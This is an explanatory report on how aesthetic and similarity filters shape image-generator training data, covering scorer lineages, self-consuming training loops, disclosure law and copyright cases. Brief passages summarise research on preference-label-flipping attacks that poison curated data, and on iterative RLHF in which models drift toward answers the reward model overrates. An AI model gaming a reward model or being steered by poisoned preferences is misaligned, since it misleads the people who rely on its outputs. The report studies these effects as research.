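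The team also used automatic attractiveness scorers. These have their own biases, as the earlier comparison of SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty showed, so the team ran them on real photographs too. The scorer trained on SCUT-FBP5500 rated White people above Black people by 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and by 0.61 in generated pictures. For the scorer trained on MEBeauty, the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.74. So the generators widened a difference that was already in the scorers or the photographs.

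Aesthetic filtering could contribute to this, since LAP and its successors keep the pictures that people like, but other steps could have the same effect. The unfiltered web already has plenty of flattering portraits. Preference tuning favours attractive faces, as Mannering and colleagues found, and companies may rewrite users' prompts or adjust the output afterwards. Comparing the data before and after filtering can show that the original pool matters more than the filter. For example, most of the surplus of male faces in the filtered part of CommonPool was there before the filter ran.

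Comparing successive versions of one product reveals little about the effect of filtering because, as Alvero and colleagues note, releases differ in training data, tuning, filtering and design all at once. The measured change can also depend on the rater. According to the automatic scorers, the gap between Midjourney's faces and real ones shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but human raters saw it grow from 0.97 points to 1.62.

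To settle it, someone would have to train the same generator twice from one pool of pictures, once on those above an aesthetic threshold and once on a random sample of the same size, and give both versions the same prompts. None of these studies does that, and it would be expensive at the scale of a commercial model. Researchers can still learn a good deal about filters at a much smaller scale, as they have with DataComp's smaller pools.

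## What happens when filtered data trains the next scorer

A model trained on filtered data can filter the next dataset. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the image-text pairs in its datasets, other teams trained new CLIP models on those pairs, and some preference models started from such CLIP models. If part of each scorer's taste carries over to its successor, a mild preference could become a strong one without anyone deciding it should. Papers and code document most of these links, but the evidence that taste builds up from one model to the next comes from mathematics and small experiments.

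### The family tree of scorers

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose et al., 2023) notes that developers used OpenAI's CLIP to build most large public image-text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B. It also lists LAION's data among the datasets other teams have used to train CLIP models.

According to Xu, the preference models PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP-H, also called ViT-H/14. OpenAI's largest standard CLIP was the smaller ViT-L/14, and the open-source community added CLIP-H later, so neither preference model seems to have started from OpenAI's own model. They most likely started from the CLIP-H trained on LAION's English image-text pairs, because Apple's and Meta's versions came out later in 2023. If so, the choices of Pick-a-Pic's volunteers and HPSv2's contractors adjusted a model that had been trained to match words and pictures on pairs selected using OpenAI's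 CLIP.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (LAP) was trained partly on ratings of generated images and then used to select training images for the first Stable Diffusion. HPSv2's raters later compared images generated by Stable Diffusion.

| Link | What carries over | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP to LAION-5B and DataComp-1B | the choice of pairs | stated in the datasets' papers |
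| LAION's English pairs to open CLIP models | what the models learned from those pairs | stated by Fang and colleagues |
| CLIP-H to PickScore and HPSv2 | the starting weights | stated by Xu, but LAION as the source of CLIP-H's training data is an inference |
| OpenAI's CLIP to LAP | the embeddings that LAP scores | visible in LAP's code |
| LAP to the first Stable Diffusion | the choice of training images | stated by LAION and others |
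| Stable Diffusion to HPSv2 and HPSv3 | the pictures that people compared | stated in the HPSv2 and HPSv3 papers |

This feedback loop had already occurred once by 2022. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain generated images, which were included because a model trained partly on ratings of generated images scored them highly.

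LAP computes every score from OpenAI's CLIP embeddings, so two pictures with the same embedding get the same score, however differently raters judged them. A new CLIP trained on filtered pairs is less constrained, since the old scorer decides only which pairs it learns from, but it can still inherit the old scorer's gaps. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) mention in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* that OpenAI's CLIP does badly on subjects newer than its training data, such as Covid-19 and the word game Wordle. Filtering with it today will therefore tend to remove good pairs on recent subjects.

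### A better CLIP is not always a better filter

Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered training data. They used CLIP models of very different quality to filter the same 128 million image-text pairs, then trained a new model on what each filter kept. One filter scored about 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP but chose equally good training data. The team concluded that the hope of improving filters round after round, by training a CLIP on filtered data and then filtering with the new model, "does not seem to be true".

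The filter's training data was what mattered. A CLIP trained only on CC12M, a fairly clean set of about 12 million captioned web images, worked about as well as OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Models trained on the data it selected averaged 33.5% over DataComp's 38 tasks, compared with 33.8% for OpenAI's filter and 25.8% with no filter.

The team then gradually replaced 10 million clean pairs with raw web pairs. The filter's accuracy fell slowly, but its usefulness as a filter dropped as soon as a small share of raw data went in. A good filter apparently needs examples that somebody has already vetted, so adding more data is unlikely to remove the need for human judgment.

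Such judgments entered Fang's best filter through its training data. It learned from 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, and then from three standard research collections, including ImageNet. Applied to DataComp's full pool, it kept the top 15%, and a model trained on that selection reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B. The team also started the filter's training from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, the older scorer, which raised the average across 38 tasks in a smaller test from 54.8% to 56.0%. They built another filter from public data alone that did about as well as OpenAI's smallest CLIP, so developers can avoid building on OpenAI's model if they accept a somewhat weaker filter.

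Later work has qualified the finding. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 11.49 million unfiltered pairs, used it to pick the top 30%, trained a second model from scratch on those, and repeated this until they had four models. The average over the 38 tasks rose from 13.5% for the first model to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6% for the next three. Filtering with OpenAI's CLIP at the same scale gave 15.8%. The last gain, 0.2 points, is smaller than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.3 points), so the gains may have been running out.

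The two results are compatible. Filtering ability seems to improve with ordinary ability among models that learn from the same kind of data, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite a five-model experiment by Evans and others that found the same. Fang's team compared models that learned from different data, where the relationship does not hold.

Repeated filtering was also an inefficient use of compute. A single model trained on all the pairs, with as much compute as the four rounds combined, averaged 18.4%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore propose a gentler method, in which one model keeps training, rescores the pool at intervals, and trains on the higher-scoring pairs twice as often as the rest. No pair leaves the pool, so one that scores badly early on can score better later. In their tests, this gave slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than training on everything (9.6% against 9.0%) and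 about the same average.

*Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes a scorer that learns to weight each pair by how much it helps a model on later tests, instead of by similarity. The taste it encodes then comes from the tests. If they are mostly ImageNet and its relatives, what counts as good data depends on which pictures their designers chose.

### Choosing from a model's own pictures

Ferbach and colleagues worked out the long-run effect of training a generator on its own pictures after people have picked the ones they like. They had in mind real products such as Midjourney, which draws four pictures for a prompt and lets the user ask for a larger version of one. A dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures.

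Let r(x) be the reward of picture x, a number for how much people like it. The generator draws K pictures, and the chance that people pick the k-th one is

P(x_k) = e^{r(x_k)} / (e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_K)})

A picture whose e^r is twice as large as another's is twice as likely to win. The next generator trains on the winners. If it learns them perfectly, then the share of each kind of picture changes by a factor that depends on its reward, and with K candidates the factor is never larger than K. When K is large, the average of e^r over the candidates settles at its average over everything the model draws, written E[e^r], and the update becomes simple:

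p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^{r(x)} / E[e^r]

Here p_t(x) is the share of picture x in round t. Pictures people like better than average gain share, and the others lose it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises by at least an amount proportional to how much rewards vary:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t[e^r] / e^{r*}

where r* is the highest reward the model can reach. The rise stops only when the variance is zero, that is, when people like everything the model draws equally. In the end only the pictures tied for the highest reward are left, in the same proportions among themselves as at the start. So variety survives among equally popular pictures and disappears everywhere else.

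Filtering is also mathematically related to preference tuning. Developers usually tune a generator to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each output's original share by e^{r/β}, where r is its reward. Filtering with many candidates for t rounds multiplies the share by e^{t × r}, which is the same result with β = 1/t. One round of filtering is therefore a mild form of tuning, and ten rounds are equivalent to tuning with a tenth of the penalty weight.

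### A worked example with two styles

Suppose a generator draws two styles equally often, and e^r is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. After one round, the first style's share is (0.5 × 2) / 1.5, or 67%. Its odds double every round, so its share rises to 80%, 89% and 94% over the next three. Over the four rounds, the average of e^r rises from 1.5 to 1.94, and its variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

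Mixing in real images slows this down. If half of each round's training data is real and stays at 50/50, the update is

p_{t+1} = 0.25 + p_t / (1 + p_t)

and the share stops where the two sides are equal, near 64%.

| Round | Only chosen pictures | One-tenth real images | Half real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 76% | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 83% | 63% |
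| 4 | 94% | 86% | 64% |
| Long run | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Real images prevent the collapse, but the tilt remains. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mix can drift from its starting point only when real data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, that is more than three-quarters.

The example understates how much the favoured style spreads in the half-real case, because its real images are unfiltered, whereas developers also run web images through scorers. If the real half had already been filtered by the same preference, it would be 67/33 in every round, and the favoured style would settle near 77%.

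Picking the best of four pictures is also harsher than LAION's method because it discards three however good they are. A rule such as DataComp's top 30% also drops a fixed share every time, so relative rules like these can go on narrowing a dataset indefinitely. LAP's usual cutoff of 5 is a fixed number, and it removes most of what it will ever remove in the first round. If a generator trained on the filtered images reproduced them exactly, all of its pictures would already score above 5, and filtering them again would remove nothing. Real generators do not copy perfectly, so some new pictures would fall below the cutoff each time.

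### Planes, cats and classifier confidence

Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. They started with a generator trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. The chooser was a formula based on a classifier with 92% accuracy. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator's output collapsed towards planes.

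In another version of the experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. Nobody had expressed a preference for any class, but the class shares drifted further apart every round because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. An aesthetic scorer could likewise shift the shares of different styles or groups of people, even if no rater had an opinion about them. When two-thirds of the data in each round was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose a little before levelling off.

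Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ran a similar experiment for 20 rounds. When the chooser initially preferred planes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95%, and every other class fell below 5%. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal. With only half real data, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks fell from about 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7% by round 20.

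The preference in this experiment was extreme: with the team's settings, e^r is about 148 times larger for a picture that is clearly a plane than for one that clearly isn't. The update formula would take planes from 10% to 94% in a single round. The trained generator seems to have moved more slowly, probably because the team kept half of the candidates each round and trained only briefly on them. The theory predicts where a loop ends up better than how quickly it gets there.

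### Choosers who disagree

So far every chooser has had the same taste. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of them choose by a different reward, r̃. Their scenario is a company that pays people to pick bad pictures on a rival's platform. With many candidates, the update is a weighted mixture:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × [(1 − φ) × e^{r(x)} / E[e^r] + φ × e^{r̃(x)} / E[e^{r̃}]]

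If pictures that score high on one group's reward tend to score high on the other's, the average reward for ordinary users still rises. If they tend to score low on the other's, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data alone does not restore the guarantee. Wei and Zhang also designed attacks that flip a limited number of preference labels to push the two rewards as far apart as possible.

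The same formula works for a minority with honest but different taste. Suppose some choosers like the second of the two styles as much as the others like the first. The second style survives only if more than a third of the choosers prefer it. At 30% it still disappears, though slowly, and at 40% it settles at a fifth of the output. Stronger tastes in both groups help the minority. If each group favours its own style by ten to one, 9% is enough for the second style to survive, because people with such strong tastes nearly always find and pick their style among many candidates.

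A scorer that averages everyone's ratings does not protect the minority in this way. If 40% of people prefer the second style, the first still has the higher average reward, so filtering by that average would remove the second style completely in the long run. If the same people chose for themselves, the second style would keep a one-fifth share. LAP learned from averages, and this drawback of averaging is hard to see after a single round of filtering.

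### Several models that share data

Pictures generated by one company's models end up in other companies' training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's output. They find that more curation can move a model away from its users' taste in this setting, whereas it always brings a single model closer.

They tested this with two CIFAR-10 generators, one whose users prefer warm colours and one whose users prefer cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. They then added 2,000 curated pictures per round to the warm model's 8,000, which raised the curated share to 60%. When at most 30% of the warm model's generated data came from the cool model, the added pictures improved the warm model's score with its own users. In a setting with a larger share from the cool model, they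 lowered it.

The obvious reason is that some of the added pictures had been made for other people's taste. But the team also constructed an example with a text model and an image model in which the added data pointed in the right direction and alignment still got worse, because the change in one model came back through the other with its sign reversed. Such reversals need strong coupling between the models. How strongly today's commercial models are coupled through web data is unknown, so the example is more a reason to be cautious about simple forecasts than a forecast itself.

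### When the scorer changes too

Most of this theory keeps the scorer fixed and lets only the generator change. For the scorers and generators descended from LAION, the worry is that both change, because people's ratings of the new generator's pictures train the next scorer.

Wei and colleagues come part of the way. In their model, the reward is the match between a picture's features and a preference vector w, and after every round w moves a little towards the average picture the generator now draws:

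w_{t+1} = (1 − β) × w_t + β × (average features in round t + 1)

Here β is the speed at which taste adapts, and w is scaled back if it becomes longer than 1. The form is close to LAP's, whose scores also come from a single direction in the embedding space. With generated data only, any kind of picture can now take over if it starts far enough ahead, because people come to like what they see and then choose more of it. The same experiment that ended with planes ended with cats when the simulated chooser began with a preference for cats.

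The team proves that, with enough real data in the mix, there is only one possible outcome, whatever the starting point. The proof requires far more real data than the experiments did. For a mild preference (a sharpness of 1 in their formulas), the proof allows at most about 0.3% generated data, while the experiment with a much sharper preference stayed stable with 10%.

A moving preference vector is still a simplification, because it represents people's taste drifting towards what they see rather than a developer retraining a scorer on new ratings. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies retraining for language models. Developers repeatedly tune the model to score highly on a reward model, collect feedback on its new answers, and retrain the reward model on that feedback. The standard method treats the reward model as fixed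 during each tuning step. Gauthier and colleagues show that this leaves out a term for how each answer will shift the reward model once it is retrained. Without that term, tuning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on feedback about those answers can reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it. They call this alignment collapse.

In their small tests, the collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. LAP is about as simple as a scorer can be, but nobody has retrained it this way. Newer preference models are closer to the tested setup, because each project tends to collect people's choices among images from the latest generators.

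In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), language models trained to imitate the previous generation's text mostly did not exaggerate its traits, because each generation copied imperfectly and lost some of them. Traits could grow when the researchers kept tuning the same model on preferences, but this growth disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time. Among scorers, the open CLIP models learned from filtered data, while PickScore, HPSv2 and Fang's best filter started from an older model's weights. If the finding carries over to scorers, starting from an older model's weights is riskier than learning from filtered data.

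*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports less reassuring results. In language models trained repeatedly on generated biographies, the gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of a failing model appeared. Some models were even getting better at predicting text, so a developer who tracked only the standard scores would have missed the widening gaps.

The closest experiment on images covers one generation. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20% to 100% of the images in a set of about 2.8 million captioned images with ones generated by an early version of Stable Diffusion, and trained a CLIP model on each mixture. They measured how the models treated gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone, and found that some biases grew while others shrank. They suggest that the original images may already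 have had the same biases as the generated ones, and that blurry generated faces may have taught the models less about people's appearance. They did not use the new CLIP models to filter data for another generation.

No published study appears to have followed successive generations of scorers and measured whose images each one drops. Nicolicioiu's four CLIP models come nearest on the filtering side, but the team measured only their performance on tasks. Among preference models, each new version of HPS did worse than the one before in Guo and colleagues' test of deliberately ugly pictures. A taste for polish that builds up from version to version could explain this decline, but so could the different raters, larger models and stricter selection of training pairs that the developers introduced between versions.

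## Who decides on the filters and what could change

At each step in the chain from one scorer to the next, a few members of the developer's own team usually choose the scorer, its raters and a threshold. LAION set its similarity cutoff after looking at examples, Schuhmann chose LAP's design by eye, and the DataComp team picked the cutoff that did best on its tests. Outsiders can contest these choices only if they know about them.

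### What developers publish

LAION released a link, a caption and a LAP score for every picture in its aesthetic datasets, so anyone can change the threshold and see the effect. Taylor and colleagues could audit LAP largely because these data were public. LAION documented where the scores came from much less thoroughly, and one of the three sets of ratings has only a single sentence of documentation.

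Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes the training data in one line, and the only word about selection is "filtered". This could mean an aesthetic predictor, a similarity filter, a nudity detector or all of them. Nobody could repeat the LAP audit on this model, because the company lists neither the training images nor their scores.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers have become secretive because of the scrutiny that LAION and its users attracted. Researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and copyright holders sued both LAION and Stability AI. If that is the reason, voluntary disclosure won't achieve much, because developers who publish more take on more risk.

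### What the law requires

The EU and California now require developers to publish information about training data. Neither set of rules would require a developer to disclose an aesthetic or quality filter, its threshold or its raters.

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content on a standard form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty began on 2 August 2025 and covers open-source models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

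Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers give the rough size of their training data, list its sources, and describe some of the processing. The processing section mainly covers steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content, and aesthetic filters serve neither purpose. The Commission says it wanted to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to protect trade secrets.

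The form also doesn't reveal what a filter did. In its first section, the European Commission (2025) asks for general information about the data after pre-processing, when the discarded pictures are already gone. A reader can't calculate a pass rate without them.

Some information may still come out indirectly. Providers have to name large public datasets, so a company that trained on LAION-Aesthetics might have to list it, and a reader could identify LAP from the name. They also have to list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content (smaller firms can list 5% or 1,000 domains). A list full of sites like Redbubble and 500px would suggest an aesthetic filter, though a reader would be guessing without knowing what was in the pool before filtering. Providers must also give information about any model that generated synthetic training data, but the notice doesn't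 require this for a model that only chose which data to keep.

The European Commission lists diversity among the purposes of the summary. Companies that build on a model could use the summary to judge how varied the training data is and take steps to protect non-discrimination and cultural diversity. Pass rates by language would help them more than a list of domains does.

California's law, AB 2013, comes a little closer. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35* is an unofficial copy of the section as amended in 2025. By 1 January 2026, developers had to post documentation for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. That period includes the release of every public version of Stable Diffusion. One of the twelve items to document is whether the developer did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", and for what purpose.

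Dropping low-scoring pictures probably counts as cleaning, but a developer could satisfy this item by writing that it filtered the data to improve image quality. Stability AI would only need to add a reason to its one-line statement. A California State Assembly committee had summarised the item as "a description of" any cleaning, which would require more, though this may only be the committee's paraphrase.

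| What an outsider might want to know | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets the developer used | yes, the large ones | sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Which websites supplied the data | the largest domains | only as part of the sources |
| Whether the developer filtered for quality | no | probably |
| Why | no | yes, if it filtered |
| Which scorer, threshold and raters | no | no |
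| What the filter discarded | no | no |

Developers can publish more than either law requires, and the EU form has space for it.

### Whose pictures developers may collect

A filter can choose only among pictures that its developer is legally allowed to copy. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION over a photograph that LAION downloaded from a stock agency's website in 2021. The website prohibited access by bots and other automated programs. The copying he objects to was a step in the similarity filter, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

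Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, ruled for LAION on 10 December 2025. Its press statement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two grounds. German law permits copying for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and the agency's ban was not machine-readable. LAION could also rely on an exception for scientific research, even though commercial companies can use its dataset.

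Under this ruling, images whose owners objected in ordinary sentences in 2021 stay in the pool. The court assessed the ban as of the time of the download, so the same sentence might count today, when software reads ordinary prose easily. The research exception, as the notice quotes it, has no opt-out. A photographer who opts out correctly may therefore stop a company from downloading the photos, but not a non-profit whose data the company then uses.

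The ruling isn't final. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report on the Federal Court's hearing of 3 September 2026, describes a dispute over whether comparing one picture with one text is data mining at all. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. A few days later, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to send the case to the EU's top court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) dates the Federal Court's decision to 17 December 2026.

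The outcome could change which pictures are available to filter. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rates in the CommonPool audit, and they have both a commercial reason to opt out and the staff to do it. If many of them did, commercial datasets would lose the pictures that pass the similarity filter most often.

### The case against one standard of taste

Guo and colleagues would object to training generators towards a single standard of beauty even if a developer disclosed everything and collected only pictures it was allowed to use. They accept that people's preferences have a statistical average, but argue that it describes an imaginary person, while real users often want something else and sometimes ask for it explicitly.

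Guo and colleagues argue that developers have their own reasons to prefer pleasant pictures, such as avoiding bad publicity and legal trouble. If a generator quietly beautifies every picture, a user who wants an ugly one has no way to refuse the developer's taste. They also think that people adjust to their tools, so users gradually come to want what the generator draws, an effect they call reversed alignment. This worry is plausible, but they offer no experiment on users.

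Guo and colleagues also use the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture (he is not the Nguyen of the translation experiments). Value capture happens when people start to pursue a simple number in place of something rich and hard to define, such as a step count instead of fitness or a grade average instead of education. They argue that a reward score does the same to beauty. A developer who set out to make beautiful pictures ends up making pictures with high scores, and the score replaces the user's judgment.

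Researchers now treat a LAP score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality picture. But developers don't always rely on such numbers. Baidu's team dropped LAP, and Schuhmann himself chose not to use a version of it with a lower error.

#### What the other side can reply

The first reply is that somebody has to set a default. A prompt such as "a dog in a park" leaves the lighting, framing and mood open, so the generator has to fill them in. Unfiltered data also sets a default, because some styles are common on the web, such as product photos on white backgrounds. Guo and colleagues largely agree. They accept general preferences as a default, provided that the generator follows users who explicitly ask for something else.

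Average preference also serves many people reasonably well. Raters do agree on which pictures are broken, and models predict average ratings better than one person's. Guo and colleagues answer that a majority's comfort doesn't justify overriding a minority, and that it doesn't have to, since a good generator can do both. Their own tests support this. The table shows HPSv3's average scores for pictures drawn from their 300 ordinary captions and from the rewritten versions that ask for faults, with the ordinary caption as its input both times. (The first column of scores is calculated from the published averages and differences.)

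| Generator | Ordinary caption | Caption asking for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux, Flux Dev tuned on preference scores | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea, tuned to its own team's taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana, from Google | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Google's Nano Banana scores about as well as Flux Dev on ordinary pictures, and its scores fall much further when it is asked for faulty ones. Tuning raised DanceFlux's scores on ordinary captions by 1.7 points, but even its deliberately faulty pictures score higher than any of the other generators' ordinary ones. Some of each drop may come from pictures no longer matching the ordinary caption, but that applies to all four generators. Nano Banana also differs from the others in far more than its tuning, so the result shows that a model can score well on ordinary captions and still make faulty pictures on request, but not how to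 achieve both.

The argument applies less directly to filters than to tuning, because filtering happens before any user has made a request that could be overridden. But a filter can remove the pictures from which a generator would have learned to fulfil a request, and rewording the prompt won't bring them back. Guo and colleagues trace aesthetic bias mainly to tuning on human feedback, which leaves out what LAP does to the training data before tuning.

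A developer's best reply is that filtering works. The DataComp results support this well for models that recognise images. The evidence for aesthetic filters is weaker, and some of it is circular. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers use LAP both to choose training pictures and to grade generators' output. A generator trained on pictures with high LAP scores should itself score well on LAP, whether or not people like its pictures more.

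### Scores that describe

Taylor and colleagues propose replacing the aesthetic score with scores that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, so that developers have to state which qualities they favour. They point to AVA as an early example, because its creators sorted contests into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. A developer with such scores could choose a mix, for example 60% photographs and 10% abstract art, instead of keeping every picture above a single cutoff score.

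Replacing one scorer with several means building and checking each of them, and any of them can fail to measure what it is meant to. Even "photorealism", which Taylor and colleagues suggest as a better description of what LAP measures, fits LAP's scores on paintings poorly.

A descriptive score can also end up judging quality. VisionReward, a preference model, splits taste into separate dimensions such as lighting, colour and detail. The instructions for its raters define what counts as bad on each dimension, and a formula adds the dimensions up into one score. Guo and colleagues argue that VisionReward overvalues brightness and cheerfulness. A developer who keeps only the most photorealistic tenth of a pool is also applying an aesthetic filter, although readers can at least tell from the score's name what it favours.

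### More raters, or a different way of counting them

Another option is to preserve the disagreement between raters. A filter on the average score treats a photograph with equal numbers of 9s and 2s the same as one with equal numbers of 5s and 6s. A filter that keeps any picture rated 8 or higher by at least 30% of people would keep the first and drop the second.

That takes more ratings. If only one person rates a picture that half of all people love, it passes half the time. With ten raters, it passes about 95% of the time. Most pictures in LAP's two smaller sets have one rating each, and ten for every picture would take about 1.7 million ratings, eight times as many as LAION had. A scorer could learn how much opinions vary from single ratings of many similar pictures, but only if many different people gave them. Such a rule would also let in pictures that some people love and others find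 offensive, so the developer would still need a separate rule about harm.

Guo and colleagues mention a proposal for adapters, small add-ons that adjust one generator to each user's taste. This would answer much of their complaint that users' tastes are overridden, but it would require data on what each person likes. Adapters are also applied after the generator is trained, so they would have little to build on if hardly any Cubist paintings had passed the filter.

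Recruiting a wider pool of raters seems simpler, and its effect depends heavily on the score threshold. If new raters cast a fifth of the votes and rated one kind of picture a point higher than the other raters did, its average rating would rise by 0.2. If pictures of that kind now have the same spread of LAP scores as the rest of LAION's, and LAP learned the change exactly, about 43% more of them would reach a score of 5. About three and a half times as many would reach 6.5, where the number of pictures falls steeply as the score rises.

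Those raters still have to be found, paid and instructed in their own languages, and the wording of the instructions can change the rankings. The main objection is that a wider pool's ratings are still averaged, and repeated filtering by that average drops minority tastes. Taylor and colleagues add that comparing groups by country can hide differences within a country. In the research on personal preferences, age and gender predicted very little about individual taste, so a demographically balanced pool might have much the same taste as the old one.

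### Publishing pass rates, or publishing a list

Developers could keep their filters and publish what passes each one. They could follow the CommonPool audit, which needed only a fixed pool, one run of the scorer, and a count of what passed in each group. Developers already have the scores, so this would take little extra computing. Reporting pass rates by language, website and type of picture would also avoid guessing people's race from photographs, which face-based pass rates require.

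Pass rates would be easy to misread, since a low rate can come from poor captions as well as from the scorer. They are also unstable for small groups, so developers would have to publish the counts too. Companies would probably object that pass rates reveal how they curate their data, which the European Commission chose to protect. This trade-secret argument is much weaker for pass rates than for thresholds or model weights, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build the filter from a 20% pass rate for non-English captions.

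A more radical proposal is to drop learned filters and select by topic. The developer publishes a list of words, keeps pairs whose captions contain a word on the list, and caps the number of pairs per word. OpenAI did something similar when it collected CLIP's training data. A cap of 20,000 would keep 1% of the pairs for a word that has two million, and all of them for a word that has 5,000. The most common topics therefore lose the largest share of their pairs, which is the opposite of exclusion amplification.

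Anyone can read such a list and complain about a missing topic, which nobody can do with LAP's 768 weights. People still decide what goes on the list, though. English Wikipedia's editors indirectly chose most of OpenAI's topics, and a list that covers the world needs people who know each language. Word matching also doesn't measure picture quality. Google's experiments on 100 billion pairs suggest that recognition models can manage without a learned quality filter, but developers of image generators have more reason to hesitate before dropping it because they care whether the pictures are sharp and well lit.

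### Who bears the cost of being included

Most of these proposals would let more kinds of pictures into the training data, and the people who made or appear in those pictures may not want that. Taylor and colleagues cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar who criticises efforts to include marginalised people in technologies that harm them. Discarding a group's pictures may lead generators to draw the group badly, but including them may lead generators to imitate it too well.

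Women are the clearest case. In 1973, researchers at the University of Southern California digitised a photograph of the *Playboy* model Lena Forsén to test image compression, and it remained a standard test picture for decades. The engineering association IEEE banned it from its publications only in 2024. Taylor and colleagues see the surplus of women's pictures in LAION's top-scoring set as the same practice on a larger scale. They also point to apps that generate nude pictures of real women and to X users who, in early 2026, were making sexual images of women and girls with the platform's chatbot, Grok. They acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether those products relied on LAP or LAION's data, so it is reasonable to fear that the filters contribute to such harm, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

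Artists whose pictures are included may be helping to improve a competitor. Taylor and colleagues write that LAION has refused to remove artists' work from its datasets. A developer could use only pictures whose makers agreed, as the participants in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions did. But that set is about an eightieth the size of LAION's subset with scores of 6 or more, so a developer who insisted on consent would have far fewer pictures to choose from, and probably a narrower range of contributors.

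Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a single score. Taylor and colleagues argue that a firm wants to present its model as the best, and admitting that different generators suit different purposes would weaken that claim. As an example, they write that Meta's researchers manipulated benchmarks to make the Llama 4 language model look better. Academic researchers compete on the same rankings. Even so, Krea tuned Flux Krea to its own team's taste, partly to avoid the typical AI look, and Tencent designed its generator Hunyuan-DiT to handle Chinese visual elements well.
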